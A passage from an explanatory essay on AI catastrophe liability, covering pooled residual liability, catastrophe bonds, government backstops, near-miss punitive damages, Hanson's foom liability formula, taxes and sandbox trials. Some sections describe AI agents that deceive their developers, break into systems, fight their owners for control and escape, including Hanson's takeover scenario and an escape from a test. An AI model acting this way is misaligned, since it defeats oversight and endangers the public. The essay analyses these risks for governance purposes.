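The cap would let Anthropic's owners keep most of a very valuable business after a disaster, so they would be less careful about the worst accidents than under a fault-based rule under which lawsuits are uncertain. They would be more careful about smaller accidents. For an accident that caused $150 billion of harm, their expected damages would rise from $37.5 billion to $150 billion. These figures ignore insurance, which would have to be enormous to change them. Trout's case for the cap is much stronger for a developer worth $20 billion than for one worth a trillion or more.

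### Making rivals pay what a failed firm cannot

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes holding the developer responsible for a catastrophe fully liable and requiring all other frontier developers to cover any damages it cannot pay. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurance companies pay the claims of a member that has failed.

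A formula would set each rival's share according to its risk, and might count computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they reflect a developer's size more than its care, so a firm could not lower its bill by testing a model for another month. The definitions in such a formula can also greatly change what a firm could owe. The nuclear scheme, for example, counts a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors as a single reactor, which cuts the most its owner could owe from $995.6 million to $165.9 million.

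### Four equal firms

Suppose four frontier developers each have $100 billion of assets and future profits worth $900 billion. Assume, generously, that victims can collect the whole $1,000 billion from a firm that causes a catastrophe. The other three firms then share the rest of the loss.

| Harm ($ billion) | Failed firm pays ($ billion) | Each rival pays ($ billion) | Share of harm paid |
|---|---|---|---|
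| 800 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 16,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $2,500 billion of harm, and one developer is considering a shortcut that would gain it $2 billion but raise the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The shortcut would be bad for society, because it would add $2.5 billion of expected harm. The owners' own expected loss is only $1 billion, so they take the shortcut. Friedman's scheme doesn't change that loss, because a catastrophe would already have cost them everything.

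It may even fall slightly. If each rival has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing the same catastrophe, the firm expects to pay an average of $1.5 billion a year for the others' accidents. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, this lowers the firm's value by $15 billion, so its owners have that much less to protect. A formula that could charge careful firms less would help somewhat. If a careful firm owed a quarter of the others' excess instead of a third, it would save about $0.4 billion a year, still well short of the $2 billion from the shortcut.

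So nearly all the benefit has to come from the rivals. Under the scheme, the shortcut would cost the three of them a combined $1.5 billion on average, instead of nothing. If they could charge the firm that amount for taking the shortcut, it would cost the firm's owners $2.5 billion in total, the same as it costs society, and the owners would refuse to take it.

To keep pooling from making firms careless, Friedman proposes that rivals pay only after the responsible firm has run out of money. But he is not sure this would be best for AI, because a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, and its staff and technology might go to someone less scrupulous. He therefore considers having the rivals pay earlier. If they started paying once the firm had paid $500 billion, its owners would lose half as much in a catastrophe and would refuse only shortcuts worth less than $0.5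 billion. He also suggests making the rivals' money a loan, which would restore the original incentive if the firm really had to repay it.

### What the rivals would have to be able to do

Friedman lets the firms decide how to restrain one another, and expects them to share safety tools, agree on audits or form a mutual insurer. To stop the shortcut, however, they would have to find out about it. No rival would pay $0.6 billion alone for an inspection that saved it $0.5 billion, but a joint body like INPO could pay on behalf of all three and keep each firm's secrets from the others. The body would need a legal right to see an unfinished model and inspectors who could judge it.

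The firms would also need a way to make members obey the pool's rules. A charge works only if the member can't leave. Exclusion would be a far more powerful penalty if the law allowed only members to operate, because an excluded firm would lose its future profits. If those profits are worth $900 billion, even a 1 per cent chance of exclusion costs the owners $9 billion on average.

Competitors could abuse that power. If they could exclude a careful firm and divide its business, each of the three might gain $300 billion, hundreds of times what it would save by preventing the shortcut. INPO's method is safer because INPO takes its warnings to a regulator and lets the regulator decide. No American regulator licenses frontier AI developers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so Congress would have to create one or give the job to an existing agency.

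Antitrust law is another obstacle. An agreement among the four firms to delay their models until they pass certain tests could make the models safer, but it could also let the firms avoid competing. American courts judge many such agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks courts would probably uphold genuine safety agreements, but favors adding an explicit exemption to the statute. The exemption would have to cover agreements about testing but not agreements about prices or who may enter the market.

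A new firm worth $5 billion, with a 0.5 per cent share of the $1,500 billion excess, would owe $7.5 billion and go bankrupt because of someone else's accident. Investors would know this before they put money in. If small firms paid nothing, large firms would pay for almost all the harm that small firms caused, and would have a strong reason to lobby to keep them out. That lobbying would sometimes be justified, because owners with little to lose take more risk.

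The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. Friedman accepts that it loses its effect if victims seldom win their lawsuits. If they had a one-in-four chance of winning, the shortcut would cost the three rivals $0.375 billion on average instead of $1.5 billion, and they would have much less reason to interfere.

### A loss that sinks all four

Harm of $4,000 billion bankrupts every firm in the scheme, including three that may have done nothing wrong. Any further harm costs them nothing, so the industry's losses are capped, as a single firm's were before pooling.

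Real firms would reach the limit much sooner. The failed developer's future profits would probably vanish, leaving only its $100 billion of assets. If the disaster also frightened customers and brought new restrictions, its rivals might lose half their value. The four firms could then pay $1,600 billion between them, so harm of $2,500 billion would ruin them all and leave $900 billion unpaid.

The Price-Anderson Act avoids this by limiting what each owner pays, both in total and in any one year. Congress could do the same for AI. A limit of $100 billion each would keep the three rivals in business, but it would raise only $300 billion, and each rival would have a fifth as much reason to prevent the $2,500 billion catastrophe.

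### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from outside investors to cover catastrophic losses. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose doing this with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors buy a bond, a separate company holds their money in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest each year. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. The separate company already has the money to pay out, whereas an insurer may have promised more than it owns.

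Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent a year and would want an extra four to six times that for taking such an unfamiliar risk. Developers would therefore pay 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years with wider participation or a legal requirement.

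Reti and Weil want developers that do badly on an independent safety index to pay more interest. At the starting size, a surcharge of four percentage points on a developer's $100 million share would cost it $4 million a year, too little to deter a shortcut worth $2 billion. The bonds would be more useful as a source of information, because investors would demand audits before buying and the price would reflect their view of each developer. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors did not understand the terms, or did not want a bond that would lose money just as their technology shares collapsed.

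The definition of a disaster is the hardest part to write. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, is quicker, but the event may occur without much harm, or a catastrophe may happen without it. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it when a court confirms liability. Paying out when losses across the industry pass some total would avoid arguments about blame, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

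### A government backstop

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes but not adopt it yet. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers won't cover. Fathom, which promotes the independent AI auditors that CSIS also recommends, sponsored the research.

The backstop would have layers like those of the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS takes these illustrative figures from an industry report whose co-authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. It wants the law to define what kind of model failure counts, how large the loss must be and which official certifies it. It cites a $1.4 billion dispute, settled only in 2024, over whether an exclusion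 for acts of war covered a 2017 cyberattack.

CSIS says that federal money should come after the industry's own capital and should not replace it. With those figures, however, federal money would replace much of that capital. If the pool held $30 billion and Anthropic caused $200 billion of harm, taxpayers could pay $170 billion while the company still had $237 billion in cash. The low figure makes more sense for the thousands of ordinary businesses that might be sued when a model they all use goes wrong, because many of them could not pay. Public money should cover a developer's liability only after the developer's own money has run out.

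### Expecting a bailout

A government may also step in without having promised to. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the effect of an expected bailout on how careful firms are. If the government pays the victims but lets the firm's owners lose everything, the owners have as much reason to be careful as before. If it rescues the firm, they keep something and so have less reason to be careful. In the example of four firms, if there were an even chance of a rescue that left the owners with half their $1,000 billion, their expected loss from taking the shortcut would be $0.75 billion instead of $1 billion.

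Even if the government pays only the victims, it can weaken a pooling scheme. If the three rivals think there is an even chance that the government will pay their $1,500 billion for them, they expect the shortcut to cost them $0.75 billion, and they will charge no more than that to allow it. The firm then faces a total cost of $1.75 billion and takes the shortcut, which is worth $2 billion to it. A law against bailouts might not change these expectations, because Congress could repeal it after a disaster. A future government might be persuaded by Friedman's reasons for keeping a failed developer in business.

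When the government openly bears the whole risk, it has to find another way to encourage care. It already does this with the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department pays all their damages, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff and directors can face criminal charges for deliberate violations.

The government could instead charge developers for the backstop. If the backstop covered the $1,500 billion that a failed firm could not pay, and the catastrophe had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the fair price would be $1.5 billion a year. A flat charge of that amount would compensate taxpayers and discourage firms whose business was not worth the risk. But like the flat premium that American banks once paid for deposit insurance, it would not deter a firm from taking the shortcut, because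 the firm would pay the same either way.

A charge that rose with the risk would cost the firm another $1.5 billion if it took the shortcut. That would make the shortcut unprofitable, just as a charge by well-informed rivals would. To set the charge correctly, officials would have to detect an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of an event that had never happened. If they detected only half the increase, they would add $0.75 billion, and the firm would still take the shortcut.

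## Charging for risk before a catastrophe

Suppose an AI developer causes a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The developer, its insurers and its rivals could pay only part of that, and if the disaster also brought down the legal system, no court could order them to pay anything. Some scholars therefore want to charge developers for the risk they take before a catastrophe happens, when courts can still make them pay.

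### Punitive damages after a near-miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Weil proposes charging AI developers for catastrophic risk through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and can add punitive damages, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would use punitive damages after a near-miss to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked but did not cause.

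For example, a system might have a 0.01 per cent chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe, which makes the expected harm $1 billion. The flaws that create this risk might also have a 1 per cent chance of causing a near-miss, such as an agent that breaks into a few companies and does $50 million of damage. If the developer must pay an extra $100 billion after a near-miss, its expected extra payment is 1 per cent of that, or $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

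A developer worth $20 billion could not pay $100 billion, so limited liability would again shield its owners from part of the cost. They would expect to lose $200 million (0.01 × $20 billion), a fifth of the $1 billion they should. The proposal would still improve their incentives a great deal, because without it they would expect to lose only $2 million from the catastrophe (0.0001 × $20 billion).

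The rarer the near-misses, the larger each award has to be:

| Chance of a near-miss | Extra award needed | Expected payment, firm worth $20 billion | Expected payment, firm worth $1,800 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1,000 billion | $0.02 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $10,000 billion | $0.002 billion | $0.18 billion |

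Punitive damages therefore work best for a valuable firm whose dangerous systems often fail in small ways before a catastrophe, and least well for a poor firm whose systems rarely give such warning.

People harmed by a small firm may have someone else to sue. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil considers an AI model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third sells. If a court found all three liable, victims in most American states could collect the whole award from whichever company could pay.

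Insurance could also cover part of the award. Weil would require it, and in a talk at Harvard College (2026) he proposed that the required cover should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. But he told Filan that the largest policies are about $10 billion, so a $20 billion firm with insurance could still pay only about $30 billion.

He would count only harms too large to insure when calculating punitive damages, and leave smaller ones to ordinary compensation. He would set the threshold for uninsurable harm low at first and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more insurance.

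### Which accidents should carry the charge

A near-miss award makes a catastrophe less likely only if the precautions that prevent the near-miss also help to prevent the catastrophe. Weil would therefore set the largest awards for accidents whose precautions overlap most with those against a catastrophe. An agent deceiving its developer and breaking into other companies' systems might be such an accident. A chatbot misstating a drug dose probably would not be, because better medical data would prevent that error without making a dangerous agent safer.

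Developers may prevent only the accidents that courts can see. Suppose the developer in the example can spend $0.3 billion to retrain its agents to respect their limits, which would halve the chance of a near-miss and the chance of a catastrophe. It can also spend $0.1 billion on a filter that blocks most ordinary break-ins. The filter would halve the chance of a near-miss but would not stop a catastrophe.

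The table compares a fixed award of $100 billion with an award that the court adjusts so that the developer's expected payment always equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. Both cost columns include the cost of precautions.

| Precautions | Developer's expected cost, fixed award ($ billion) | Developer's expected cost, adjusted award ($ billion) | Expected harm from catastrophe ($ billion) |
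|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Retraining | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Filter | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

With a fixed award, the developer buys only the filter. Once it has the filter, retraining would save it only another $0.25 billion in expected awards, which is less than retraining would cost. The developer has fewer accidents, but a catastrophe is as likely as before.

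If the court adjusts the award, the developer retrains its agents and does not buy the filter. The court would have to double the award to $200 billion for a developer that had only the filter, because each near-miss would then represent twice as much catastrophic risk. To do that, the court would have to know that the filter had made near-misses rarer without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Weil accepts that developers might respond this way, so he proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. In the example, the filter is the cheapest way, so the developer would pay little or nothing extra after a break-in. This removes the reason to hide the danger behind a filter. However, the court could then make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk only after a different kind of accident,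 one that retraining alone could have prevented.

The proposal also fails if the catastrophe is likely to come without warning. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near-misses. Developers' expectations matter as much as what happens, because a firm that thinks it will never have a near-miss will ignore the award. Weil also says that courts could not sensibly make a developer pay for harm that results when its progress leads rivals to hurry.

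### What a jury would have to decide

A jury would have to estimate the risk that the developer should have seen when it released the system. The accident is evidence about that risk, but Weil warns juries against giving it too much weight, since the developer did not know how the system would fail. He expects the two sides' experts to disagree.

He thinks juries don't need to be accurate as long as they are unbiased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is true only of developers that can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion. The average award is $100 billion, but a firm worth $120 billion pays only $70 billion on average. Erratic juries therefore weaken the incentive for any firm that the higher awards would bankrupt.

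American law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer would owe none unless a statute removed that requirement. Weil wants strict liability, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a tiger, which are already subject to it. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and a statute could not change that. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio would be valid. An extra $100 billion for a $50 million accident is a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

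### Hanson's formula for AI takeover

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme before Weil did. His *Foom Liability* addresses "foom", a scenario in which an AI system secretly finds a way to improve itself very quickly, its values change, and it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this is less likely than many others do, and wants a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low.

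Hanson argues that because so many things must go wrong in this scenario, there should be many more cases in which only some of them do. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail. Making owners pay more the closer they came to disaster would also give them a reason to prevent it. Like Weil, he wants strict liability and compulsory insurance.

His formula for the damages, with his multiplier written as k, is

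D = (M + H) × kᴺ.

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed minimum sum and k is a number greater than 1. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
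- it stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $10 million, the harm is $1 million and k is 3. If none of the conditions applies, the owner owes $11 million. If all eight do, it owes $72 billion. Because M is a fixed sum, the owner could owe a lot even for an escape that did almost no damage, which suits incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion.

The amount owed for that incident would also depend heavily on borderline judgements. The owner would owe $297 million if a jury decided that three conditions had contributed to $1 million of harm, and $2.7 billion if it also found intentional deception and negligent monitoring. Weil raises this objection to the formula in his conversation with Filan. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but several of the conditions are matters of degree, and Weil sees no good reason to give them all the same weight.

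The legislature's choice of k matters even more. With all eight conditions and the same harm, the owner would owe $2.8 billion if k were 2 and $721 billion if k were 4. The formula does not ensure that expected damages equal expected harm, whereas Weil's method aims at that directly. But a jury can more easily decide whether an AI deceived its owners than whether the chance of a catastrophe was 0.01 or 0.001 per cent. Weil would welcome a simpler formula that came close to his own, but doubts that anyone can write one yet.

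Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI takeover is much more likely than Hanson does, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, supports the scheme over a pause in research and suggests that the most ambitious developers should insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

Both schemes also give developers a strong reason to keep near-misses out of court. A firm that expected to owe $100 billion for a $50 million accident could offer the victims twenty times their loss, $1 billion, and still save $99 billion. Hanson later suggested that most of the extra money should go to a wider group than the victims. That would avoid giving victims a windfall by chance, but it would make them more willing to settle privately, because they would gain less from a trial. A public official might therefore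 need the power to bring the case.

### A tax on expected harm

A government could instead charge the developer when it releases the system. In the example, the tax would be 0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion. A firm worth $20 billion could pay that, but not $100 billion after a near-miss. The tax is smaller because every developer that takes the risk pays it, not just the one in a hundred that has a near-miss. Economists call a charge on harm to outsiders a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

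The government must estimate both the added probability, d, and the harm, H, before anything has gone wrong. If experts' estimates of d range from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent, and their estimates of H from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, the tax could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion.

Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, tells Filan that AI is harder to tax than carbon. Two drivers who each emit a tonne of carbon dioxide at the same time do the same damage, so officials only have to count tonnes. But two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. If officials could measure each system's danger in advance, Weil says, they could decide whether to allow its release instead of taxing it. He grants that a tax might still be useful then, because officials would not know how much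 good the system would do.

A court that sees a near-miss knows more about the system than a tax official did when the system was released. But the court learns this only after the developer has taken the risk, and only if the near-miss comes before the catastrophe.

### Asking underwriters to price imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce better estimates. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate how likely each one was and how much damage it would do. Officials would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process with new or improved scenarios.

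American terrorism insurers already do something like this. A 2024 government questionnaire described a car bomb exploding at 11 a.m. on a named street corner in Atlanta and spreading radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills. They could not rely on past claims because no such attack had happened.

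Carpenter and colleagues want to correct the habit of assuming that nothing worse than past events will happen. They also think the process could calm exaggerated fears, because a scenario that seems plausible in outline may look much less likely once someone has to explain each step.

The terrorism exercise is easier than the one proposed for AI, because insurers only had to estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off. AI underwriters would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was. Setting a tax or a punitive award is harder still, because it requires estimating how much one developer's decision changed that likelihood. A price for one detailed scenario also leaves out its many variants and disasters nobody has imagined.

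### Testing first, then paying

A trial could reduce the uncertainty before the whole public is at risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that can first offer its system to a small group of users. The developer chooses how novel the system is, and more novel systems have less predictable effects on outsiders. In the model, the trial reveals the harm perfectly. Under limited liability, the developer never owes more than its revenue from the system.

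They find that regulatory approval alone is not enough, because developers would still build systems that are too novel. Liability alone would work if developers could pay for all the harm, but not if their liability is limited. A compulsory trial followed by liability comes close to the best outcome even with limited liability.

An example with invented figures shows why. A system would bring its developer $10 billion in revenue, which is also what it is worth to its users. It has a 10 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of harm, and otherwise does none. The expected harm to outsiders from releasing it without a trial is $20 billion, twice the benefit. But the developer can lose no more than its revenue, so it expects to keep $9 billion and releases the system.

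If a trial shows that the system is harmless, the developer releases it and earns $10 billion. If the trial shows that the system is harmful, damages would take all the developer's revenue. The developer then gains nothing from a release, and withdraws the system if it would suffer any of the harm itself. The limit on liability no longer matters, because it applies only to systems that the developer doesn't want to sell.

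The result depends on the trial being perfect. Suppose the trial detects only half of the harmful systems. A system that passes still has about a 5.3 per cent chance of causing harm, so the expected harm is $10.5 billion. Society would be slightly better off without the release, but the developer expects to keep about $9.5 billion and releases the system.

A compulsory trial also delays systems that are safe enough to release at once. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this drawback small because a trial usually takes up only a small part of the time a system is in use.

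### When developers and regulators disagree

The model and its recommendation had changed by the 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles). The latest version (2026) assumes that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and that the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial. The developer no longer chooses how novel the system is, because it has already designed it.

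Liability deters an optimistic firm less, even one that can pay for all the harm it might cause. If the regulator in the example puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent and the developer puts it at 1 per cent, the regulator expects $20 billion of harm but the developer expects to pay only $2 billion. The developer therefore releases the system for $10 billion of revenue.

A tax based on the regulator's own estimate would stop that release, but it would not lead to trials of the right size. A developer that is sure its system is safe expects to profit from it later, so it runs a larger trial than the regulator would want. To correct this, the regulator would have to tax more optimistic developers more heavily, but then every developer would claim to be pessimistic. If the regulator charges all developers the same rate per user, some trials will be too large and others too small.

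Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator make two decisions. It first either allows immediate release or requires a sandbox trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to either allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. The European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes, and financial regulators in more than 50 places have used them. The 2026 version of their paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily choosing a limited trial.

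Limited liability strengthens the case for these rules. Because the trial no longer removes all doubt, damages capped at revenue fail both before and after it. A tax in advance leads to the right decision on full release, but once the tax takes all the revenue from a trial, adding users costs the developer too little, so the trial grows too large. The two-stage rule still works.

The 2026 result is compatible with the earlier finding that approval is insufficient. In the 2023 model, approval failed because it did not stop developers from building systems that were too novel, and the 2026 model leaves out the choice of how novel a system to build. A regulator that faces both problems may need liability as well as approval.

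The advantage over taxes is also narrower than it seems. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could achieve the same result if it took all the revenue of any developer that ran a trial of the wrong size or released a harmful system, which makes it a rule with a very large fine. They also measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that overestimates the danger would block useful systems, and this would count as a success in their model.

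For catastrophes, the most doubtful assumption is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so that a trial with 1 per cent of the public does 1 per cent of the harm. A single agent could cause all the harm by escaping from the trial, as the Hugging Face intruders escaped from a test. Where release cannot be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator must make a single decision at the start to allow or forbid it.

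### Safety rules for firms that cannot pay

Shavell's classic 1984 economic argument for direct safety rules is that they work better than liability when injurers could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. A rule applies before any accident, so a firm has to obey it however little it owns.

The fine for breaking a rule can also be far smaller than the harm and still deter violations. In the example with the filter, retraining costs $0.3 billion. If inspectors catch half of the developers that skip it, a fine of just over $0.6 billion would make skipping it unprofitable. The fine depends on how much the firm saves and how likely it is to be caught, not on the $10 trillion catastrophe, so a firm worth $20 billion could pay it. The $1 million maximum under SB 53 would be far too low.

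This approach works well only if the regulator knows which precautions are worth taking. Retraining was worth requiring because it halved a risk with an expected cost of $1 billion. If it had cut that risk by only a tenth, the rule would have made developers spend $0.3 billion to prevent $0.1 billion of expected harm. If the regulator had required the filter instead, developers would have spent $0.1 billion each and left the catastrophe as likely as before. Shavell therefore thought liability had the advantage where firms understood their risks better than the government did.

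That is Weil's main argument against relying on rules for AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that accident law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI properly. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He told Filan that even the leading developers do not know how to build safe systems, but they are better placed than Congress to find out. He accepts safety rules as long as the law specifies that obeying them does not protect a developer from lawsuits.

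Shavell favoured using rules and liability together. Rules would set a minimum level of precaution, and liability would give a firm a reason to do more if it knew of further worthwhile precautions. If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, liability would give it the strongest reason to take precautions that also prevented smaller accidents, whose damages it could pay.
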